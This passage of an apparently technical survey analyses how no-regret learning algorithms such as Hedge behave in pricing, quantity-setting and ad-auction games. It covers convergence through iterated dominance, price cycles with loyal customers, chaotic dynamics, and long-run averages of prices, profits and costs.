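### The theorem for mean-based sellers

Bichler and colleagues proved a general version of this argument using the correlated rationalizable set. This is the largest set of actions in which each action is a best reply to some joint probability distribution over rivals' actions in the set. In a finite game, it contains the actions that survive iterated dominance, where an action is also eliminated if a random mixture of others always beats it. If every player uses a mean-based algorithm, the share of rounds in which all of them play inside this set tends to one with probability one. If only one action per player survives, the probability that each player chooses that action in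 the current round also tends to one.

The hard part of the proof is handling the sellers' memory of earlier rounds. Suppose a price earns at least δ less than some better price whenever the rivals charge surviving prices, but as much as D more in other rounds. If the rivals charged surviving prices in a fraction P of past rounds, the worse price's average payoff is lower by at least Pδ − (1 − P)D. This bound is clearly positive only when P is close enough to 1. Each stage of deletion must therefore last long enough to outweigh all the earlier ones, and in the proof the stages lengthen geometrically.

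In the linear market with 21 prices, δ is only 0.00075, while profits can differ by more than 0.3. The proof therefore requires rivals to have charged surviving prices in about 99.9 per cent of all rounds before the next deletion. The sellers in the table settled much faster than the proof guarantees, because the guarantee has to cover the worst case among all finite games and cannot rely on the simple structure of linear demand.

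The theorem allows for random noise in payoffs, sellers who enter at different times, and sellers who use different mean-based algorithms. It therefore covers two Hedge sellers with very different step sizes.

Its implications for prices depend on which prices survive. For symmetric markets with linear demand and any number of sellers, Bichler and colleagues prove that at most two survive, the menu prices on either side of the exact Nash price. (If the Nash price is on the menu, the two are that price and the next one up.) For all-or-nothing demand, they prove that only the lowest price survives, as long as it is above cost and the menu is fine enough.

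The proof for the all-or-nothing case shows that some other price is always better than the highest price any seller still charges. If rivals often charge that top price too, undercutting it by one step wins the whole market. If they rarely do, a seller charging it almost never sells anything, whereas the lowest price always brings in some profit. Either way, sellers stop charging the top price, and the same reasoning then applies to the next one down.

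In the duopoly with 21 prices between 0.05 and 1.00, the first deletion removes every price above the monopoly price of 0.48. Nine more deletions remove one price each, until only 0.05 is left. With more closely spaced prices, the number of deletions would grow roughly in proportion to the number of prices. But under linear demand, closer spacing would add only a few deletions, because each one cuts the remaining price range to a third of its size.

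In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) separately proved that both sellers also end up charging competitive prices in an all-or-nothing duopoly with fixed total demand. Both sellers use mean-based algorithms with vanishing regret, and the step size depends on a known horizon, so this is not quite the fixed-step case.

### Logit demand and games with complements

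The narrowing intervals in the linear market illustrate a more general result. As Bichler and colleagues report, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) showed that in games with strategic complements, the highest and lowest actions to survive iterated dominance are both Nash equilibria. If every seller charged the highest possible price, each seller's best reply would be a lower one. No seller should charge more than that reply, so it becomes the new ceiling, and the best reply to the new ceiling is lower still. The ceiling falls until it reaches a price that is a best reply to itself, which is a Nash price. A floor rises from the lowest possible price in the same way. If there is only one Nash price, the floor and ceiling meet there.

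Logit demand fits a slightly different form of this pattern. The ratio of the profit from a high price to the profit from a low one rises with the rival's price, which is enough for the same argument. In the logit duopoly from the first table of test markets, working out the best replies narrows the price range from 1.00–2.00 to 1.32–1.69, then to 1.41–1.57 and 1.45–1.51. The range closes in on 1.47, the exact Nash price when sellers can charge any amount.

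Real menus are finite, however, and a finite menu can have several Nash prices even when the continuous game has one. Bichler and colleagues had no proof for this case, but they computed the surviving prices for their logit markets and found either one price or two neighbouring ones, all of them Nash prices.

Nisan and Zerah have since proved a bound that holds for every symmetric logit duopoly. If the menu includes prices on both sides of the Nash price and neighbouring prices are at most ε apart, iterated dominance removes every price more than 2ε from the Nash price. With prices 0.05 apart, at most 1.40, 1.45, 1.50 and 1.55 remain. This bound is looser than the numerical result. For logit markets with more than two sellers, or with unequal sellers, the evidence is still only numerical.

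Their theorem also applies to sellers they call "domination-avoiding", which learn to stop charging any price that did worse than some particular other price in almost every past round. This requirement is weaker than being mean-based, and multiplicative weights meets it even with a shrinking step. Low external regret alone is not enough, because Nisan and Zerah prove that in a logit duopoly where customers cannot refuse to buy, some algorithms with vanishing regret reach arbitrarily high prices against each other.

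### Which property does the work

Price competition with linear demand is a potential game, but that isn't enough to explain why Hedge settles there. Congestion games are also potential games, and Hedge can cycle or become chaotic in them when the step is large. Bichler and colleagues mention that multiplicative weights converges in potential games and cite Palaiopanos and colleagues for it, but that theorem is about the linear update, not Hedge. Hedge also ends up close to the Nash price in all-or-nothing price competition, which is not a potential game, and in logit price competition, which in general is not one either.

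| Game | Potential game? | What iterated dominance leaves | Hedge with a large fixed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drivers, two equal roads | Yes | Both roads | Can cycle |
| Linear demand, equal sellers | Yes | One price or two neighbours | Ends up there |
| All-or-nothing demand, fine menu | No | The lowest price | Ends up there |
| Logit demand, two equal sellers | No | Prices within two menu steps of Nash | Ends up there |

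Hedge settles in the price games because iterated dominance removes nearly every price, whereas in the road game it removes neither road. Strategic complements alone do not explain the difference, because the road game can be relabelled to have them too. If the names of the two roads are swapped for one of the drivers, both drivers want to choose the road with the same name, so their choices are complements. The new names do not change how the drivers behave, so the cycle remains.

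### Where the guarantee weakens

When two prices survive, the theorem does not determine how sellers will move between them. Suppose a linear-demand menu offers only 0.375 and 0.425, which lie equally far below and above the Nash price. Each is a best reply to itself. If one seller initially favours the low price exactly as strongly as the other favours the high one, their probabilities follow the same equation as the two drivers', with an effective step of 0.0015η. A cycle is therefore possible, but only if η is above about 5,300. It would move prices by at most 0.05, and the slightest asymmetry between the sellers would end it.

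Coarse price menus can matter more under all-or-nothing demand. If the two lowest prices are 0.05 and 0.15, two sellers who both charge 0.15 earn about 0.064 each. Undercutting to 0.05 would earn only 0.0475, so 0.15 is a Nash price as well as 0.05. With only these two prices, identical Hedge sellers end up at 0.15 if their starting probability of charging it is above about 0.59, and at 0.05 if it is below that. Bichler and colleagues measure the collusion index from the highest Nash price on the menu, so 0.15 would not count as supra-competitive.

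Iterated dominance cannot start if the menu includes a price equal to cost. Every price earns nothing against a rival who charges that price, so no price is always strictly worse than another. Prices may still fall in that market, but this theorem can't be used to show it.

Bandit feedback weakens the guarantee further. The bound exp(−ηtg) then applies to the gap between estimated payoffs, and the estimates stay reliable only if the seller keeps trying every price. If the seller explores at a fixed rate, no price's probability can fall to zero, so the algorithm is no longer mean-based. With 21 prices and one round in ten spent on a random price, each price always has a probability of at least 0.0048. The known mean-based versions of Exp3 instead reduce exploration very slowly, and Bichler and colleagues consider them impractical. Their simulations mostly use a fixed rate, and prices still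 end up close to Nash.

The linear market suggests why. If a seller charges 0.40 except when it picks a random price from the menu, its average price is 0.40 plus a tenth of the exploration rate. The rival's best menu price remains 0.40 until that average passes 0.475, which would require random prices in more than three rounds out of four. The definition of a mean-based algorithm is therefore stricter than competitive pricing requires in this market. This calculation shows that 0.40 would remain the best reply, but it does not prove that sellers with bandit feedback would reach it.

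Slow convergence is a larger practical concern. Wu, Xu and Yao (2021), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, studied learners who see only noisy payoffs from their own actions. They constructed games in which standard algorithms with steps that never increase, including the family that contains exponential weights, need exponentially many rounds to drop every action that iterated dominance removes. The cause is again memory, because an action's early payoffs keep counting in its favour long after the rivals' behaviour has made it a bad choice. They proposed a version of Exp3 that gradually discounts old payoffs and proved that it needs only polynomially many rounds.

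The bound that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove for their price game is also enormous. With k prices and a horizon of T rounds, sellers reach competitive prices within a number of rounds proportional to k^(3k)·√(T ln k). For 20 prices, that number is less than T only if T exceeds roughly 10^156. This is an upper limit, so actual sellers may be far quicker, but the proof doesn't guarantee competitive prices within any period that matters to a customer.

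The competitive result needs every seller to learn in this way. In the same all-or-nothing duopoly with fixed demand and no costs, if one seller draws a random price between 0 and 1 every round, the other wins with probability 1 − p when it charges p. A seller using Hedge therefore earns p(1 − p) on average and settles near 0.50, although no Nash price is above 0.02 when the menu has 100 prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove more generally that if one seller uses any algorithm with vanishing regret and the other earns at least what random pricing would bring, the average price stays above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however fine the menu, and both sellers profit from it.

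## Market games in which Hedge does not settle

Under linear, logit and all-or-nothing demand, iterated dominance removes almost every price, and Hedge stops choosing the removed prices. In some other markets, iterated dominance removes none. Undercutting is profitable while prices are high, but once they are low, a seller can earn more by giving up on bargain hunters and charging its remaining customers a high price. Best replies therefore cycle between undercutting and returning to a high price. No price is a best reply to itself, so the market has no pure Nash price, and in the only equilibrium sellers choose their prices at random.

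### A market with loyal customers

The following market is a constructed example. Each of two sellers has one loyal customer, who buys from that seller at any price on the menu. Two further customers, the shoppers, buy from whichever seller is cheaper and split evenly if the prices are equal. The sellers have no costs, and they can charge 1.00, 0.70 or 0.48. A seller's profit is its price times its number of customers:

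| Own price | Rival charges 1.00 | Rival charges 0.70 | Rival charges 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 2.10 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.48 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0.96 |

The best reply to 1.00 is 0.70, the best reply to 0.70 is 0.48, and the best reply to 0.48 is 1.00. The last step breaks strategic complementarity, because when the rival cuts its price from 0.70 to 0.48, a seller's best reply rises from 0.48 to 1.00.

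The game has one Nash equilibrium, in which both sellers charge 1.00 with probability 0.209, 0.70 with probability 0.309 and 0.48 with probability 0.482. Against a rival who mixes like this, every price earns about 1.21. If both sellers charge the same price, each earns more than in equilibrium when that price is 1.00 (earning 2.00) or 0.70 (earning 1.40), and less when it is 0.48 (earning 0.96).

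The same table describes a market with limited capacity. Suppose all four customers want the cheaper product but neither seller can serve more than three. The cheaper seller then serves three customers and the more expensive one serves the fourth. Edgeworth predicted price cycles among sellers with limited capacity. *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2021) describes his account, in which prices fall gradually while sellers undercut each other and jump up once capacity limits start to bind. Edgeworth thought the order of these phases was predictable but their length was not.

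### Why Hedge leaves the equilibrium

Suppose both sellers use Hedge with expected payoffs and start from the same probabilities x. They then stay identical for ever. To track how far they are from the equilibrium x*, we can use relative entropy, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions:

D(x) = Σ x*(a) · ln(x*(a)/x(a))

It is zero at the equilibrium and grows without limit as the probability of any price approaches zero. Substituting the Hedge formula for the next round's probabilities x′ gives

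D(x′) − D(x) = ln Σ x(a) · exp(η · u(a)) − η · Σ x*(a) · u(a)

where u(a) is the expected profit of price a against a rival who plays x. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents, so the first term on the right is at least η · Σ x(a) · u(a). The distance therefore rises by at least

η · Σ (x(a) − x*(a)) · u(a) = η · (x − x*)′A(x − x*)

where A is the profit table. The two sides are equal because every price earns the same against x*, so subtracting the profits against x* changes nothing. Avramopoulos (2020), in *Evolution toward a Nash equilibrium*, restates a lemma from earlier work that implies the same bound: the distance after a Hedge step is a convex function of the step size. (The main result of the 2020 manuscript fails, as its author acknowledges, but the error is in a different lemma.)

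It remains to check the sign. Let g be the amount by which x exceeds x* in the probability of charging 1.00, and let G be the same difference in the probability of charging 0.70 or more. Multiplying out the table gives

(x − x*)′A(x − x*) = 0.30 · g² + 0.22 · G²

This is positive unless x equals x*, so both sellers move further from the equilibrium in every round, whatever the step size. A smaller step only slows them down. With η = 0.1, a small shared deviation doubles about every 130 rounds, and with η = 5, about every two rounds.

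The coefficients 0.30 and 0.22 are the gaps between neighbouring prices. With two shoppers and a menu of any length, the expression is a sum over pairs of neighbouring prices. Each term is the gap between the two prices times the square of the difference in the probability of charging at least the higher price. Loyal customers do not affect the expression, because a seller's sales to them do not depend on the rival. So the result does not depend on the three prices chosen here, as long as the equilibrium uses every price on the menu.

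By contrast, Avramopoulos (2016), in *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights*, studied equilibria near which this expression is negative. He proved that a linear multiplicative-weights rule returns to such an equilibrium from nearby if its step size is chosen suitably. No step size makes play settle in the market with loyal customers.

### Ever longer phases

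The proof also rules out cycles among identical sellers, because returning to an earlier state would mean returning to an earlier distance. Li-Yorke chaos requires cycles of every length, so it is impossible too. Instead, the sellers spiral outwards until nearly all the probability is on one price at a time. The table shows their path from equal probabilities with η = 5, and its later figures are approximate.

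| Most likely price | Rounds | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 to 7 | 7 |
| 0.48 | 8 to 45 | 38 |
| 1.00 | 46 to 135 | 90 |
| 0.70 | 136 to 1,365 | 1,230 |
| 0.48 | 1,366 to 13,600 | 12,300 |
| 1.00 | 13,600 to 45,500 | 31,900 |

The phases lengthen because Hedge weights each price by its total payoff over all past rounds. While both sellers charge 1.00, the total for 0.48 falls behind by 0.56 per round. Once they switch to 0.70, it catches up by only 0.04 per round, so the phase at 0.70 lasts 14 times as long as the phase at 1.00 before it. Similarly, each phase at 0.48 lasts 10 times as long as the preceding phase at 0.70, and each phase at 1.00 lasts 2.6 times as long as the preceding phase at 0.48. A full cycle therefore takes 364 times as long as the one before. The step size affects how soon this pattern begins but not these ratios.

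If the sellers repriced every ten minutes, the final phase in the table would last about seven months. Both would charge 1.00 throughout, the price that maximises their joint profit, and an outsider could easily take this for stable collusion. Yet neither would be punishing the other for undercutting. Each could earn 2.10 instead of 2.00 by charging 0.70, but would rarely do so because 0.70 did so badly in the previous phase. The next phase, at 0.70, would last more than eight years.

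Rounding can make a simulation appear to converge in a game where the exact Hedge rule never does. The probabilities of unused prices become so small that an ordinary program rounds them to zero. In this example, a program that stores the probabilities themselves would set the probability of the price 1.00 to zero at about round 510. Hedge cannot raise a probability from zero, so both sellers would end up charging 0.48 permanently, although that is not a Nash price.

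### Forgetting turns the phases into a steady cycle

Economists have studied the same kind of instability in fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player responds to the average of its rivals' past play. Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle for ever instead of approaching the only equilibrium. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins extended this in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (2009) to monocyclic games, which generalise rock-paper-scissors. In these games, exactly one alternative does better than matching the opponent's action, and following these better replies leads through every action and back to the first. The three-price market is monocyclic. For example, 0.70 is the only price that does better than matching a rival's price of 1.00.

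To test whether the equilibrium is stable, Benaïm and colleagues subtract the matching profit from each column of the payoff table, so that matching always earns zero. If the equilibrium payoff is then negative, the equilibrium is unstable under continuous best-reply learning. Here the payoff is about −0.10, because undercutting a rival gains at most 0.10, while a firm on the wrong side of a price difference loses between 0.26 and 0.56. Beliefs about the rival's price therefore approach a triangle, known as a Shapley polygon, and cycle around it forever.

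The phases don't grow if sellers gradually forget, shrinking their log odds by a fraction σ each round, as Bielawski and colleagues' drivers did. This version of Hedge is algebraically identical to Benaïm and colleagues' weighted stochastic fictitious play, in which players give more weight to recent rounds and choose with some noise. The forgetting rate is σ and the noise level is σ/η. Benaïm and colleagues proved that as both become small, the average of play converges to a definite point, even though current play keeps cycling. In the three-price market, that point puts a weight of about 0.20 on the price 1.00, 0.40 on 0.70 and 0.39 on 0.48.

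These frequencies are not far from the equilibrium, and the average price is almost the same, at 0.68 compared with 0.66. But the sellers now charge the same price nearly all the time, so the shoppers seldom find a bargain. Although the sellers never settle on a price, their long-run average profit is about 1.35, compared with 1.21 in equilibrium. That gives the cycle a score of 0.18 on the profit version of the collusion index, whose top is both sellers charging 1.00. Benaïm and colleagues proved that cycling gives higher payoffs than equilibrium in every monocyclic game with this kind of instability.

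In other games, the Nash equilibrium is a much worse guide to how learners play. Benaïm and colleagues add a fourth strategy to a version of rock-paper-scissors, and the resulting game's only equilibrium uses the new strategy 85 per cent of the time. From almost any starting point, learners who follow best replies eventually stop using the new strategy.

### Sellers who differ, and prices drawn at random

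The proof requires the two sellers to start with identical strategies. If they start with different strategies near the equilibrium, we can split their deviations from it into a shared part and a difference. With a step size of η = 5, the shared part grows by about 40 per cent per round, while the difference shrinks by about 5 per cent. The sellers therefore become more alike at first as they move away from the equilibrium. In the two-road game, the difference grew fastest and broke up the cycle. The difference also grows in this game when the step size is above about 6.

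Later, the sellers switch prices at slightly different times. If each switch is treated as instantaneous, the gap in their timing grows about twelvefold per circuit while the phases grow 364-fold, so sellers who are nearly in step spend a growing share of their time at the same price. This calculation doesn't cover sellers who start far apart, who might follow some other path.

More general results for separate learners support the same conclusion. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria: They do not mix* (2020) proves that, under a family of learning rules that includes the continuous-time limit of Hedge, a point can attract all nearby paths only if every player uses a single action there. A random-price equilibrium therefore cannot attract all nearby paths.

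Sampling prices makes the equilibrium even harder to maintain. Suppose that both full-feedback sellers are exactly at the equilibrium with η = 5, and one of them happens to charge 1.00. Against that price, the other seller would have earned 0.66 more by charging 0.70 than by charging 0.48, so its update multiplies the odds of 0.70 relative to 0.48 by 27. The three prices earn the same on average but not in any single round, so the next update moves the seller away from the equilibrium. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) uses this property to prove that mixed equilibria are unstable under learning from partial information, in games without coincidental ties in payoffs. For zero-sum games, *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that sampled play also tends towards the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability.

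### Sales and price dispersion

The three-price market is a small version of the model in Varian's *A Model of Sales* (1980), which explains why shops hold sales. Informed customers buy at the cheapest store, while uninformed customers choose a store at random. If all the stores charged the same price above average cost, one of them could cut its price slightly and win every informed customer. If they all charged a price too low for such a cut to be profitable, they would lose money. The stores therefore draw their prices at random, and no single price has positive probability.

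If the two sellers in the example could charge any price up to 1.00, in equilibrium they would randomize over all prices from one third to 1.00. A seller earns 1.00 at either end of that range, serving only its loyal customer at the top and three customers at the bottom. *It takes two to tango* (1992) shows that this symmetric equilibrium is the only one in the two-firm version of Varian's model, but that with more firms there is also a continuum of asymmetric equilibria.

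Whether sellers can learn such an equilibrium depends on how customers search. Hopkins and Seymour (1999), in *The Stability of Price Dispersion under Seller and Consumer Learning*, found that sellers can learn it in some cases if customers' behaviour stays fixed. Cason and colleagues state the condition for a related model in which each buyer sees one, two or three prices. The equilibrium is stable under a broad class of gradual learning rules if the logarithm of a seller's sales is a convex function of its price rank, counted from the cheapest, and unstable under all of those rules if the function is concave.

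When no buyer sees more than two prices, sales fall in a straight line with rank. The logarithm of a straight line is concave, so the equilibrium is unstable. The market with loyal customers and shoppers belongs here, with half the buyers seeing one price and half seeing two. If instead 80 per cent of buyers see one price, 10 per cent see two and 10 per cent see three, the equilibrium is stable. The cheapest seller then wins so many extra customers that it pays to keep prices spread out. This stability concerns the distribution of prices across a population of sellers, so it doesn't contradict the result that two separate learners cannot settle on a mixed equilibrium. (In laboratory markets, Cason and colleagues observed cycles under both sets of conditions, but larger ones in the unstable case.)

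If buyers learn as well, the only stable equilibrium in Hopkins and Seymour's model is the monopoly price. If sellers' prices are close together, searching is not worth its cost, and if nobody searches, no seller gains from undercutting. Prices can therefore settle at the monopoly level without any collusion.

Realistic price menus are usually not monocyclic. On a menu with steps of 0.05, for example, both 0.95 and 0.90 beat matching a rival at 1.00. The theorem about a single Shapley polygon then doesn't apply, and Benaïm and colleagues warn that games with more than three strategies can have several polygons or chaotic paths. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Varian's Model of Sales* (2012) reports that cycles can occur in a model of this type and attract nearby paths. The cycles need not follow the order of best replies, so sellers may not undercut each other one step at a time as in Edgeworth's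 story. Simulations with more prices suggested, but did not prove, that there is only one such cycle.

### When firms choose quantities

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on total output. If one firm produces more, the price falls and its rivals want to produce less. Quantities are therefore usually strategic substitutes, like the drivers' choices of road, and firms that adjust simultaneously can overshoot the equilibrium.

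Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and firms have no costs. A firm's best reply is then to produce (1 − rivals' output)/2. If all n firms produce d more than the equilibrium output, each one's rivals produce (n − 1)d too much in total, so each firm responds by producing (n − 1)d/2 less than the equilibrium output. This error changes sign every round, and its size halves with two firms, stays the same forever with three, and grows by half with four. With four firms, the equilibrium output is 0.20 each, and firms that start at 0.21 move to 0.185, then to about 0.22, and eventually alternate between 0 and 0.50. Shi and Zhang (2019) point out in *No-Regret Learning in Cournot Games* that Cournot's own proof of convergence covers only two firms.

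Hedge is more stable than a rule that responds only to the last round, because it responds to the whole history. As with prices in the linear duopoly, each firm's probabilities centre on the best reply to its rivals' average past output. That average changes less and less over time, so even four firms should approach equilibrium if the quantities they can choose from are spaced closely enough.

Overshooting can return when firms have only a few quantities to choose from. For example, suppose two firms each choose between producing 0.25 and 0.40. The larger quantity earns more against a rival who produces 0.25 (0.140 compared with 0.125), and the smaller one earns more against a rival who produces 0.40 (0.0875 compared with 0.080). For identical firms, the update is exactly the routing map, with an effective step of 0.0225η and a balance point where each firm chooses 0.40 with probability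 two thirds. The balance point loses stability when η exceeds 400, and the map becomes chaotic at some larger value. On payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, 400 corresponds to a step of 24, so instability is a remote possibility for any sensible program.

Shi and Zhang proved a much broader convergence result. They assume that costs are convex and that price falls with output along a straight line or a concave curve. If every firm's external regret vanishes, outputs converge to the unique Nash equilibrium, whichever algorithms the firms use. The convergence is "in measure", so outputs can still be far from equilibrium in a vanishing share of rounds. For example, a firm could produce nothing in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and still have vanishing regret. After T rounds, the convergence bound shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4) for a standard algorithm that receives only its own firm's profit,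 and to T^(−1/2) for one that also receives how profit would change with output. The theorem does not cover fixed-step Hedge, because its regret guarantee does not go to zero.

Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Markets*, show how much these assumptions matter. Their firms use gradient ascent, which changes output by the step size times the slope of the profit function. Customers spend a fixed total sum, so the price is that sum divided by total output, and the price curve is convex. With two identical firms, a unit cost of 1 and total spending of 1, output follows

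new x = x + η · (1/(4x) − 1)

The equilibrium is x = 0.25. It is stable for η below 0.50, and the theorem establishes Li-Yorke chaos from 0.75 upwards. When output is low, the price is high and the profit slope is steep, so both firms expand too far. With η = 0.75, a path from 0.30 runs through 0.18, 0.50, 0.12 and 0.88. (Above η = 1, the formula can give negative output, so it describes a market only over a narrow range of chaotic steps.)

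For n firms with unit cost α, the chaos threshold for the step size is 3(n − 1)/(n²α²), which falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. A step size below the threshold for two firms can therefore be above it for fifty. The theorem again assumes that all firms start identically, but Cheung and colleagues also simulated 10,000 firms with different costs and random starting outputs, and total output still fluctuated irregularly. In a duopoly where each firm plays its best reply, the equilibrium becomes unstable when one firm's cost exceeds about 5.83 times the other's.

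None of these rules is Hedge, which keeps a running score for every item on a seller's menu. A gradient-ascent firm moves a single quantity up or down. The result is evidence that simple profit-seeking rules can be chaotic in a standard market model, but it gives no threshold for Hedge. Cheung and colleagues also proved that another rule, proportional response, converges to a market equilibrium when firms take prices as given, which is a reasonable approximation if every firm is small. Under this rule, each firm divides its spending between products in proportion to the revenue each product brought in last time.

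### Programs that bid for advertising

The newest chaos results for market software concern autobidders, programs that buy advertising space on behalf of advertisers. These programs set bids, not prices. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, study bidders that try to win as much advertising value as possible without paying more in total than it is worth. Each bidder's bid in an auction is its value for the advertising space times a multiplier, which is the same across all auctions. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder raises its multiplier when it has paid less than the value it won and lowers it when it has paid more.

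Two bidders and two items are enough for chaos. Suppose that each bidder values its favourite item at 2 and the other item at 1, and that both start with the same multiplier m. Each wins its favourite and pays m, the rival's bid, which leaves a surplus of 2 − m. The update is an exponential form of mirror descent, a general method that also includes Hedge:

new m = m · exp(η · (2 − m))

The update for the multiplier m resembles Hedge but has no rescaling step, because m is not a probability. The rest point m = 2 is stable when the step size η is below 1. At η = ln 3, or about 1.10, the multiplier can alternate between 1 and 3. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the map is Li-Yorke chaotic when η is at least ln 5, or about 1.61. Biologists know the same equation as the Ricker model of fish populations.

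Bidding less than an item's value never helps these bidders, so a sensible program might keep its multiplier at 1 or above. With that floor, the same market settles into a two-round cycle instead of becoming chaotic. The need for identical starts is easier to remove. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a market in which a single bidder faces only reserve prices, the minimum prices the seller will accept. A simple gradient rule there reproduces the logistic map, a textbook example of chaos.

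The effect on the auctioneer's revenue also differs between markets. In the two-item market, average revenue stays at 4 even under chaos, because a multiplier that neither grows without bound nor shrinks to zero must average 2. In the single-bidder market, average revenue and the value of the advertising are both well below their equilibrium level of 2 under chaos.

All these examples depend on large steps. Anagnostides and colleagues also studied bidders who adjust continuously, which removes step size as a cause. They proved that such bidders can imitate a wide class of other systems as closely as desired, including Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known to behave chaotically. When they simulated this imitation, small differences between paths grew exponentially, at a rate of about 0.14 per unit of time. This is numerical evidence that the market itself is chaotic, but they did not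 prove it. The market is also highly artificial, with auxiliary bidders and a carefully chosen range of values and reserve prices, so the result doesn't show how often real advertising auctions behave this way.

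## What can be predicted about averages when prices never settle

Chaos makes it hard to forecast the next price, because a tiny error in measuring today's probabilities can grow until the forecast is useless. But customers and competition authorities usually care more about the average price, the sellers' average profit and how much customers lose over a year. These three can move differently, as the linear duopoly shows. In the table, consumer surplus is the amount customers were willing to pay beyond what they paid.

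| Both sellers charge | Average price | Profit per seller | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 in every round (Nash) | 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.432 |
| 0.60 in every round | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.300 |
| 0.40 and 0.80 in turn | 0.60 | 0.168 | 0.312 |

The last two rows have the same average price, but customers lose less when prices alternate, because they buy more in the cheap rounds. Sellers also earn less. So even a perfect forecast of the average price would not be enough to work out how much harm was done.

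### Exact averages in the road game

In the routing game with linear costs, the share of the crowd on road 1 averages exactly b even under chaos. Chotibut and colleagues proved this for every mixed start with some simple bookkeeping on the log odds:

log odds after T rounds = starting log odds − a · Σ (x_t − b)

The share always stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, so the log odds are bounded. The sum of the deviations is therefore bounded too, and dividing it by T gives an average deviation that shrinks to zero as T grows.

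The gap between the average share and b shrinks quickly. With b = 0.75 and a = 24, the long-run share can lie anywhere between about 0.13 and almost 1, but its deviations from 0.75 never add up to more than about 0.66 in either direction, however many rounds we count. The average over 100 rounds is therefore within 0.007 of 0.75.

Chotibut and colleagues extended the result to any number of roads, and to crowds of two groups with different step sizes. The result depends on costs rising linearly with traffic. If costs rise with a higher power of traffic, the two roads still cost the same on average, but the average split can differ from the equilibrium split.

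### Frequencies and costs

Many quantities of interest are not linear in x, so averaging them requires knowing how often each value of x occurs. An invariant measure can describe these frequencies. It is a distribution over states that the learning rule leaves unchanged. If we started many copies of the game with shares drawn from this distribution, the shares would have the same distribution a round later. A *natural* invariant measure also gives the long-run frequencies for a whole range of starting points, not just a few special ones.

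In *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, Bielawski and colleagues studied the routing map with these measures and proved that the average of any quantity linear in x, such as the cost of road 1, equals its Nash value. The average of a convex quantity, whose graph curves upwards, is at or above its Nash value, and the average of a concave one is at or below it.

The crowd's total cost is convex. Relative to its equilibrium level, it averages

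1 + (average of (x − b)²) / (b(1 − b))

So each road's average cost over time is the same as in equilibrium, but the average cost per driver is higher, because more drivers use a road on its crowded days than on its quiet ones. Chotibut and colleagues also derived a ceiling on the average of (x − b)². With b = 0.75 and a = 24, it implies that fluctuations raise total cost by at most 82 per cent.

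A narrower prediction may require knowing where the crowd started. Bielawski and colleagues found two stable cycles at a = 26 and b = 0.3868, one of four rounds and one of six. Iterating the map gives these values:

| | Four-round cycle | Six-round cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Share on road 1 | 0.05, 1.00, 0.00, 0.50 | 0.96, 0.00, 0.16, 0.99, 0.00, 0.22 |
| Average share | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Total cost relative to equilibrium | 1.69 | 1.75 |

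The starting share determines which cycle the crowd ends up in. Someone who knew a and b but not the starting share could predict the average split exactly, but only narrow the extra cost to 69 or 75 per cent. Bielawski and colleagues' simulations also suggest that two separate chaotic patterns coexist at a value of a between 27 and 27.01.

An earlier result makes some chaotic games easier to predict. If b is a fraction k/n in lowest terms and a is large enough, almost every path ends in a cycle of n rounds. With b = 0.75, the crowd would then eventually repeat itself every four rounds, although the map is still chaotic in Li and Yorke's sense.

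### From roads to markets

A few market games reduce to exactly the same map, including the earlier example of two identical firms that each produce either 0.25 or 0.40. Chaos there would require an enormous step size, and even then each firm's output would average its Nash value, 0.35. Profit is a concave function of the probability of producing 0.40, so fluctuations in that probability would lower average profit, but by no more than 5 per cent.

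Suppose two Hedge sellers with longer price menus update on expected payoffs. Each round, the log odds between any two of a seller's prices change by the step size times the difference in their expected payoffs. If no price's probability ever approaches zero, the log odds stay bounded, so all of the seller's prices must earn the same on average in the long run. A price's expected payoff is linear in the rival's probabilities, so all prices would also earn the same against the rival's average strategy. The two average strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, even if current play never settles. With three or more sellers this can fail, because expected payoffs then depend on products of the rivals' probabilities.

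The condition is demanding even for two sellers. It fails in the market with loyal customers, where the phases keep lengthening and the probabilities of the unused prices shrink towards zero. The average price doesn't settle there either. The average over all rounds so far rises to about 0.85 by the end of each phase at 1.00 and falls to about 0.50 by the end of each phase at 0.48, while the equilibrium average is 0.66. These swings become slower over time but stay the same size.

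Nobody has proved a general counterpart of the invariant-measure results for price games. The proofs for the routing map use special properties of one-dimensional maps. For example, the routing map's graph has only two turning points, and every stable cycle must attract at least one of them, so the map has at most two stable cycles. A price game between two sellers with 21 prices each has 40 dimensions, because 20 of each seller's probabilities can vary freely. Bielawski and colleagues leave higher dimensions as an open problem and warn that the measures there can be far more complicated, and even fractal.

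Fluctuations hurt drivers, but they can raise profits for learners in other games. *Beating the Best Nash without Regret* (Ligett and Piliouras, 2011) describes a game in which each of three players earns nothing for matching the previous player's action and 1 or M for differing, depending on the action. In the only Nash equilibrium, the three together earn 3M/(M + 1). Under the continuous-time limit of Hedge, they cycle instead and together earn M + 1. With M = 5, they earn 6 when cycling and 2.5 in equilibrium.

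### A guarantee that covers every game

External regret gives a weaker prediction that needs no knowledge of the path. For payoffs between 0 and 1, K prices, T rounds and step size η, a Hedge seller with full feedback has an average regret of at most

ln K / (ηT) + η/8

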